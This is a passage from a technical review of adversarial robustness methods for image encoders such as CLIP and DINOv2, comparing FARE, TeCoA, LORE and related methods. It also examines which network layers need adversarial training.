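| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
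| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the 13 other datasets at either training budget. On Stanford Cars, where CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE trained at 2/255 scores 70.5% and TeCoA 50.1%. Under attack at the training budget, their robust accuracies on the 13 datasets are within a point. Two of these datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which favours TeCoA. Without them, FARE has 42.3% robust accuracy at 2/255 and TeCoA 42.1%.

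On ImageNet, TeCoA does much better than FARE, partly because it learns from the labels. CLIP misclassifies a quarter of ImageNet's images. TeCoA's training corrects some of these errors, while FARE trains the encoder to reproduce the features that led to them. But at 2/255, TeCoA's lead grows from 6 points on clean images to 16 under attack, so learning from the labels probably doesn't explain the whole lead. TeCoA's attack searches for perturbations that confuse ImageNet classes. FARE's attack maximises feature distance and can use its perturbation budget on changes that barely affect those classes, as with the Max-Mahalanobis heads.

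FARE and LORE change the original features by different amounts. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original encoder's clean features, measured on 500 ImageNet validation images.

| Encoder, training budget | Clean images | Under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

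At the 2/255 training budget, TeCoA moves clean features about seven times as far as FARE in squared distance. Most of TeCoA's drift is present before any attack. Some of this drift may be a change in feature length, which would not affect CLIP's own classifier, so 236.9 may overstate the loss of class information. The drop on Stanford Cars shows that the features' directions have changed too. Training FARE with the larger budget increases its drift on clean images but reduces it under attack.

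FARE loses robustness faster than TeCoA when the attack exceeds the training budget. After training at 2/255, FARE's robustness on the other datasets falls from 43.1% to 20.5% as the attack grows to 4/255, while TeCoA's falls from 43.6% to 27.0%. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that training on image–text scores gives more consistent robustness in classification.

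The training recipe affects the comparison between FARE and TeCoA less on unfamiliar datasets than on ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the smaller ViT-B/32 at 1/255, using two passes and ten-step attacks instead of the original ten passes and two-step attacks. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, which may explain part of the disagreement between published TeCoA results. On the other 13 datasets, robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. FARE had similar robust accuracy on those datasets, at 38.0%, but its clean accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 53.1% for the retrained TeCoA.

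### LORE: a limit on clean drift

FARE has no setting for the balance between clean accuracy and robustness other than the perturbation budget. At large budgets, clean accuracy also collapses early in training and may not recover. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, respond by limiting how far each clean feature may drift:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

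for almost every image $x$. The objective is FARE's loss. The limit scales with the length of the original feature vector, and $\rho$ is usually 0.1. A feature vector of length 10 may then drift by at most 3.2 units, whose square is 10.

Like freezing the head, the constraint cannot lower the best attainable loss, so any gain in robustness over FARE must come from easier training or better generalisation. Khodabandeh and colleagues favour easier training as the explanation, arguing that the constraint keeps training away from poor local minima.

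Gradient descent can't handle a separate constraint for every image directly. LORE therefore uses a Lagrangian, which charges the encoder a price $\lambda(x)$ for exceeding the limit:

$$\max_{\omega}\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2 + \lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2-\rho\|f_0(x)\|^2\big)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda_\omega(x)$ comes from a small two-layer network with weights $\omega$, which takes the original features $f_0(x)$ as input. A final softplus function keeps its output positive. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD once, updates the encoder five times with the multipliers fixed, and then updates the multiplier network once:

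$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\big(\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2-\rho\|f_0(x)\|^2\big)\,\nabla_\omega\lambda_\omega(x).$$

In the example with length 10, a squared drift of 15 exceeds the limit by 5, so the multiplier rises and the next encoder updates pull the clean feature more strongly toward the original. A squared drift of 4 is within the limit, so the multiplier falls. In the experiments, multipliers were high early in training, when FARE's clean accuracy collapses, and these high multipliers kept the clean features close to the original ones.

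With the multipliers fixed, the encoder minimises FARE's loss plus a weighted penalty on clean drift. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that using a constant weight and no constraint gave lower robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. The benefit of LORE must come from adjusting the weight during training, adjusting it for each image, or both. When they learned one multiplier for all images, clean accuracy stayed about the same but robust accuracy was clearly lower. A single multiplier also limits only the average drift, so one image can exceed its limit if another stays well below its own.

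Even the full method does not strictly enforce the limit. The multiplier network can represent only some functions of the image, and for non-convex models such as neural networks, solving the Lagrangian problem does not necessarily solve the constrained one. The paper bounds the difference between the two, but the proof sets the multiplier to zero even where the constraint may be active, so the bound should contain an extra term proportional to the average multiplier.

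### What the constraint protects

If a clean feature stays within the limit, its cosine with any text embedding changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$, or 0.63 for $\rho=0.1$. A tighter calculation from the same assumption gives 0.32. Even this bound is far too loose to guarantee that the prediction stays the same, since the correct class may lead by only 0.1 in cosine. Drift in a random direction would typically change a given cosine by only about 0.014 in 512 dimensions. Clean accuracy is therefore preserved because the drift is mostly in directions that have little effect on the predictions, which the constraint does not ensure.

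The constraint also applies only to the exact clean image. LORE's results on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, illustrate a possible consequence. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of DINOv2 and tested them on ImageNet with a fixed classification head, using AutoAttack's version of PGD as the attack. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Encoder, training budget | Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
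|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14, 4/255 | FARE | 69.2 | 60.7 | 30.7 | 2.9 |
| ViT-S/14, 4/255 | LORE | 77.3 | 60.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| ViT-S/14, 8/255 | FARE | 55.1 | 48.9 | 30.0 | 8.1 |
| ViT-S/14, 8/255 | LORE | 75.1 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 13.7 |
| ViT-B/14, 4/255 | FARE | 78.3 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 6.5 |
| ViT-B/14, 4/255 | LORE | 80.2 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/14, 8/255 | FARE | 69.4 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 16.0 |
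| ViT-B/14, 8/255 | LORE | 80.5 | 65.0 | 48.5 | 21.8 |

With ViT-S/14 trained at 4/255, LORE's clean accuracy is 8.1 points higher than FARE's, but its lead shrinks to 0.1 points under a 1/255 attack, and FARE is slightly ahead under a 4/255 attack. With ViT-B/14 trained at 8/255, LORE's accuracy falls 15.5 points between clean images and a 1/255 attack, but only another 5.3 points between 1/255 and 2/255. LORE's constraint may keep the features of clean images in place while the features of slightly perturbed images move away from them.

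Ordinary image damage does not seem to have this effect. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, a CLIP encoder trained with LORE at 2/255 was much more accurate than one trained with FARE.

### LORE and FARE on CLIP

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with both methods at several budgets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same 13 unseen datasets as before.

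| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, 2/255 | LORE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | LORE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 35.0 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| 8/255 | 31.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 24.2 |
| 10/255 | 28.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 17.1 | 22.5 |

LORE outperforms FARE in every comparison, and its advantage in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget used in training. FARE trained at 10/255 is less robust to attacks of size 4/255 than FARE trained at 4/255, so training at the larger budget failed rather than trading clean accuracy for robustness. Other CLIP encoders show the same pattern on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For example, ViT-B/16 trained at 8/255 has 26.5% clean accuracy with FARE and 70.5% with LORE.

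Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is weaker than the PGD-type attacks. The LORE encoder trained at 4/255 keeps 33.5% accuracy under Square Attack at that budget, apparently on ImageNet, compared with 17.8% under the PGD-type attacks.

The FARE baseline is a more serious problem. Three groups have trained FARE on ViT-B/32 at 4/255, and the LORE paper's version is the weakest:

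| Encoder | Trained by | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 unseen datasets, clean | 13 unseen datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 42.6 | 10.7 | 44.7 | 18.2 |
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | 51.1 | 14.8 | 48.6 | 21.9 |
| FARE | Nguyen and colleagues | 52.7 | 19.1 | 47.6 | 23.5 |
| LORE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 50.1 | 17.8 | 50.2 | 22.5 |

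LORE is 2.6 points more accurate than Nguyen and colleagues' FARE encoder on clean unseen datasets and 1.0 point less accurate under attack. Nguyen and colleagues also used a harder test, with the full AutoAttack rather than two of its components. The clean ImageNet figures are not exactly comparable, because even the original CLIP scores 59.8% in the LORE paper and 62.2% in Schlarmann and colleagues' paper.

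Learning rate may explain much of the difference between the FARE runs. Nguyen and colleagues used a rate five times that of the other two groups. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised theirs tenfold, FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2%, while its clean accuracy on the unseen datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%.

LORE also updates the encoder five times per batch. Khodabandeh and colleagues gave FARE the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but do not report giving it the extra updates. In their tests, LORE does better with three or five updates per batch than with one. They also report that LORE often reaches a given robust accuracy in less training time, but a FARE run with five updates per batch would test the constraint more fairly. LORE's advantage over a well-tuned FARE is therefore uncertain at the standard budget of 4/255. The evidence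 for LORE is stronger at 8/255 and above, though nobody seems to have published results for a FARE retuned for those budgets.

### The costs of matching the original features

Both methods copy the original encoder's errors. A FARE encoder with zero loss would make exactly CLIP's predictions, with or without an attack, so with ViT-L/14 it would score 74.9% on ImageNet. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, CLIP scores 52.0%, barely better than guessing, so matching it perfectly would be useless. LORE makes errors even harder to correct. If the original feature lies on the wrong side of a decision boundary, the encoder has to move it at least as far as the boundary to fix the prediction, and the constraint may not allow a move that large. Khodabandeh and colleagues describe this dependence on a good pretrained encoder as a limitation.

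FARE's other drawback is that it penalises drift equally in all directions of the feature space. A head with ten classes uses at most nine of ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions' worth of directions to tell the classes apart, so some of the penalty is unnecessary for any one head. However, penalising drift in all 512 dimensions protects the heads that users may choose later.

The waste appears to be moderate. Cui and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to directions the text encoder responds to, improved on a plain squared distance by less than a point. However, their loss also included TeCoA's cross-entropy, so training already accounted for which directions mattered for ImageNet.

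Nguyen and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two encoders side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. Each loss has an extra term that aligns the encoder's clean outputs with the other's, and the final encoder is a running average of their weights. With ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255, CARE reaches 62.2% clean accuracy on the 13 unseen datasets and 34.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 61.1% and 32.4% for FARE. On ImageNet, it gains 7.7 points over FARE in clean accuracy and 13.8 under attack.

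FARE's loss alone therefore doesn't achieve all the robustness possible, even on unseen datasets. But CARE trains two encoders instead of one, and its learning rate was five times the one used for those FARE results. On ViT-B/32, where Nguyen and colleagues retrained every method, CARE still beat FARE on the unseen datasets by 1.5 points on clean images and 2.1 points under attack.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that compatibility itself limits robustness. They trained LLaVA with an encoder the same size as FARE's that had been adversarially trained on web-scale images and captions without having to match CLIP's features. Under a strong attack at 8/255, its average captioning score was 41.57, compared with 13.03 for FARE, and its accuracy on questions about images was 25.92%, compared with 14.19%. It also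 did better on clean images.

The two encoders differ in far more than compatibility, since FARE was only briefly fine-tuned on ImageNet. A smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, also without the matching requirement, did worse than FARE on both tasks under the same attack. Malik and colleagues also found that a single linear layer could map the features of two related web-scale encoders into CLIP's feature space and keep much of CLIP's ability to classify new datasets, along with robustness. Robust features may therefore be easier to make compatible with existing heads than their argument suggests. Since FARE needs no labels or captions, running it on a similar number of web images would separate the effect of compatibility from that of scale.

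## Which layers have to be trained for robustness

Few of the methods so far were tested for what a network loses when its head is left out of adversarial training. Experiments that freeze other parts of a network give indirect evidence of this loss. Freezing the head loses little if a network can become robust while its late layers keep their old weights, but it loses something useful if training the head alone can make a network robust.

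### Retraining early or late layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, split ResNet and VGG networks into six modules, the last of which is the head in a ResNet. They trained a whole network on clean images, then reinitialized some modules and trained only those adversarially. They also did the reverse, retraining parts of an adversarially trained network on clean images. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 300 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 200 PGD steps. Adversarial retraining used an equal mix of clean and perturbed images.

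Adversarially retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images destroyed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

They also varied how many of ResNet-18's early layers they trained adversarially, one layer at a time. The gain in robustness levelled off after the first seven layers, when the head and the other late layers were still frozen with their weights from clean training. Clean accuracy dropped suddenly when they adversarially retrained the last module before the head. They suspect that on small images this module already does part of the classification.

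Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. On ImageNet, however, the middle modules of ResNet-50 also mattered a great deal. On every dataset, retraining the late layers alone was not enough. The tests used PGD rather than AutoAttack, so they are better evidence about which layers matter than about how robust the networks were.

Two years earlier, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had started from robust networks in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They divided one of these, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, into 17 blocks. They then reset the last few blocks and retrained them on clean images for 20,000 steps. Retraining only the head and the last normalisation layer slightly raised accuracy under PGD attack. As they retrained more blocks, robustness suddenly dropped.

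A robust encoder therefore doesn't need a head trained on perturbed images, at least under PGD. This supports the idea behind Adv-DPNP, whose head is meant to learn only from clean images.

Shafahi and colleagues next froze the whole encoder and trained a new head on clean images from a different task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD at 8/255. With a normally trained encoder, accuracy under PGD was zero in every row.

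| Encoder trained on | New head trained on | Clean, normal encoder | Clean, robust encoder | PGD-20, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 71.44 | 58.48 | 15.86 |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 80.20 | 64.96 | 25.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66 | 41.59 | 11.63 |

The two half-CIFAR-100 results average 61.72% clean accuracy and 20.51% under PGD. Shafahi and colleagues compare this with 59.87% and 22.76% for a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. The comparison favors the new heads, because each covers 50 classes rather than 100. The encoder also limits how much robustness transfers to a new task. With a robust ImageNet encoder and a budget of 5/255, a new CIFAR-10 head reached 22.66% under PGD, while adversarially training the same architecture on CIFAR-10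 gave 53.11%.

Training the encoder on clean images as well can raise clean accuracy, but it needs a restraint. Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the new features and those of the original robust encoder:

$$L\big(Wf(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\|f(x)-f_{\mathrm{robust}}(x)\| .$$

In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.005 gave 79.35% clean accuracy and 17.61% accuracy under PGD. Clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with a frozen encoder, at the same robustness. Reducing the weight to almost zero raised clean accuracy to 89.07% but lowered robustness to 0.61%. FARE later used feature matching for the opposite purpose, to make an accurate encoder robust without losing its accuracy.

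### Training only the head

A geometric argument shows why adversarial training of the head alone has little chance on a fragile encoder. For a frozen encoder $f$, the attacker can move the features of an image $x$ anywhere in the set

$$R(x) = \{\,f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Training the head doesn't change this set. Suppose the sets for a cat image and a dog image share a feature vector. The head assigns that vector a single label, so it must be wrong for one of the two images, however many layers it has.

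A linear head can fail at a smaller budget than a deeper one, because the features it assigns to a class form a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. It therefore fails if the convex hulls of the two sets (the smallest convex regions around them) overlap, even if the sets themselves don't. A deeper head can still separate sets that don't touch, but the sets grow with the budget until no head can separate them.

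In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) froze a small transformer trained with DINO, a method for training image encoders without labels. They then adversarially trained a head to sort ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. A linear head did not generalise properly, so they used one with three hidden layers. After five passes through the data, adversarial training worked for small perturbation budgets but collapsed for larger ones. At a budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, close to the usual 8/255, the perturbed features had moved to a region where the head could no longer separate the classes.

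The high accuracy in the paper's second experiment is not evidence against this, because the attacks targeted a fixed, undefended copy of the model and not the newly trained head. Rando and colleagues trained the head on clean images and on images perturbed by these attacks. It correctly classified 98.7% of test images perturbed in the same way at a budget of 0.03, but only 93.3% of clean images. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. The head had probably learned to recognise traces that the fixed attack left in the features.

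Adding layers to a head can also make it look more robust than it is. When Shafahi and colleagues put a head with five hidden layers on a normally trained ImageNet encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from zero to 6.61%, but accuracy under the C&W attack was zero. The deeper head had only saturated the softmax, as in the clean-trained frozen-head networks.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, adversarially trained only the linear heads of two larger, normally pretrained transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a set of photographs in about 250 classes. Accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 stayed below 5% on both datasets. Replacing the ImageNet encoder with CLIP, which was trained on far more images, did not solve the problem.

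### Frozen diffusion features

Some encoders may be partly robust without adversarial training. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, so its internal features must stay informative when the input is noisy. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to each CIFAR-10 image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small head on the features, without adversarial examples. A head with one attention layer reached 81% clean accuracy and 46.0% under AutoAttack, about the same as an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

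The paper's other results cast doubt on that figure. The same network had 33.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD alone, and accuracy under the full set of attacks should never be higher than under any one of them. Linear heads on the same kind of features had 5% accuracy or less under AutoAttack.

The random noise is a likely reason for the inconsistency. The classifier draws new noise each time it processes an image, so a perturbation that works with one draw can fail with the next. An attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_M$, a technique called expectation over transformation:

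$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_x L\big(h(f(x+\delta,\eta_m)),\,y\big),$$

where $h$ is the head. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report that a simple evaluation of this kind could reduce the 46.0% to 17.3%. They also trained a linear head on a diffusion model with the noise held fixed. It was more robust than a normally trained network at small budgets, but far from competitive with adversarial training.

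Diffusion features were more useful as a training target for the encoder. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary classifier and passed its features for each perturbed image through a small projection network. An added loss pulled the projected features towards the diffusion model's features for the same image. With this loss, a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images improved from 91.12% to 92.32% clean accuracy and from 63.35% to 64.09% accuracy under AutoAttack.

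### When the starting head matters

The experiments above suggest that training the head contributes little to robustness, but a bad head can harm the encoder during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues showed this with a Swin transformer that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning for a new dataset normally starts with a random head. Their method, robust linear initialisation, first freezes the encoder and trains the head adversarially, then adversarially fine-tunes the network.

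The comparison of the two starting points covered five datasets and four fine-tuning methods. One method updates every layer, and the other three update the head and a small number of other weights. On average, the trained head raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD by 2.44 points. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 3.53 points, with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 on the three high-resolution datasets.

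Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the method that updates every layer and for a network in which only the head was trained. PGD uses ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Random start, clean | Random start, PGD | Trained head first, clean | Trained head first, PGD | Head only, clean | Head only, PGD |
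|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 | 59.12 | 94.18 | 60.85 | 84.16 | 37.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 | 35.62 | 76.25 | 37.38 | 67.65 | 25.46 |
| Caltech256 | 77.35 | 49.13 | 83.78 | 55.42 | 81.79 | 54.47 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 70.83 | 31.55 | 74.28 | 32.03 | 69.88 | 24.56 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 | 24.79 | 91.55 | 45.57 | 91.55 | 45.45 |

Most of the robust gain comes from Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned to recognize the breeds. Without this dataset, the average gain over the four fine-tuning methods falls to 0.7 points under PGD and 2.3 on clean images. On Stanford Dogs, the fully fine-tuned network also performs almost the same as the one in which only the head was trained, with identical accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 8/255. Hua and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation result,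 which probably came from before the encoder had changed much. The trained head helped on this dataset mainly by preventing damage from fine-tuning.

A random head can cause that damage because the cross-entropy gradient moves the features along combinations of the head's weight vectors. If those vectors are random, the first updates push the features in directions unrelated to how the encoder already arranges the classes. The encoder starts to change before the head has adapted to it, and can lose robust features. A head that already fits the encoder produces smaller and better-directed updates.

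Another experiment supports this explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean Caltech256 images, networks that updated only the head kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than networks that also updated other weights.

Starting from a head trained on clean images also helps. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning with this head reached 83.23% clean accuracy and 52.85% accuracy under PGD. This achieved most of the gain in clean accuracy from robust initialisation and more than half of the gain in PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained head improved PGD accuracy by only 0.2 points over a random start, compared with 1.7 points for the adversarially trained head.

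Freezing a poorly matched head could make the problem worse. A trainable random head soon adapts to the encoder's features, but when the head is frozen, only the encoder can adapt. This matters little when training starts from scratch, because the encoder has no useful features to lose. With a robust pretrained encoder, a preset head in an arbitrary orientation could do lasting damage to the features, even though a flexible encoder can in principle adapt to any such head.

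To guard against a mismatch between the head and the encoder, the designer can align a simplex head with the encoder's current class means by rotating it before freezing, or insert a linear layer that makes the preset head reproduce the scores of a trained one. A head built from CLIP's text embeddings needs neither step, because pretraining has already matched those embeddings to the image encoder.

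Hua and colleagues did not freeze their trained head during the second stage. Freezing it would show whether a good head needs further training or only has to be good at the start.

### Methods that choose what to train

Recent methods select small parts of a network for adversarial fine-tuning and freeze the rest. If the head was among the candidates, their selections could indicate whether it matters for robustness.

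CLAT, which Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, starts from a partly trained robust network and looks for layers that amplify perturbations. Let $F_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$, with $N_i$ entries. The method measures how much an attack changes each output and compares neighbouring layers:

$$\mathcal{W}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|, \qquad C_i = \frac{\mathcal{W}_i}{\mathcal{W}_{i-1}} .$$

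It fine-tunes the roughly 5% of layers with the largest $C_i$ so that the network classifies clean images correctly and these layers' outputs change less under attack. It reselects the layers every ten passes. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.89% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.48% to 42.86%. The baseline is weak, though, since ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 46.74% under AutoAttack in *Robust Alignment*.

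None of the layers the paper lists is the last one, going by each network's nominal depth. In ResNet-18, for example, CLAT trained layer 11 and later switched to layer 4. The head's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is unimportant. The index formula divides by the number of outputs, so going from 512 features to ten scores multiplies the head's index by about 51. Unless its weights are very small, the head should rank near the top. Its absence suggests that the search excluded it, which the paper does not discuss.

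The index may also be less informative than it seems. With ResNet-18, fine-tuning the layers with the smallest index gave 40.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, while fine-tuning randomly chosen layers gave 33.50%. Random layers should score between the best and the worst, so the random runs probably differed in some other way.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) selects individual weights to train. Its method, SAFT, runs one pass of adversarial training, adds up the size of each weight's gradient, and then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest totals. In transformers, SAFT searches only the attention and feed-forward layers, so it can never select the head.

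The table compares SAFT with adversarial fine-tuning of every weight on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at 8/255.

| Network | All weights, clean | All weights, AutoAttack | SAFT, clean | SAFT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.04 | 41.16 | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S | 83.09 | 40.53 | 78.13 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B | 72.00 | 35.92 | 67.37 | 33.20 |

As described, SAFT keeps every unselected weight at its pretrained value. The pretrained ViT-B already had 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it must have had a head suited to CIFAR-10 before adversarial training began. If the code follows the description, SAFT froze this head from clean training and matched the accuracy of full adversarial training under attack on ViT-B. The reported number of trainable weights cannot confirm that the head was frozen, because a ten-class head has fewer than 8,000 of ViT-B's 85 million weights.

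SAFT loses 2.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy, but the frozen head may not be the cause, because SAFT also freezes more than 95% of the encoder. Training the head along with the selected weights would separate the two effects and require almost no extra computation.
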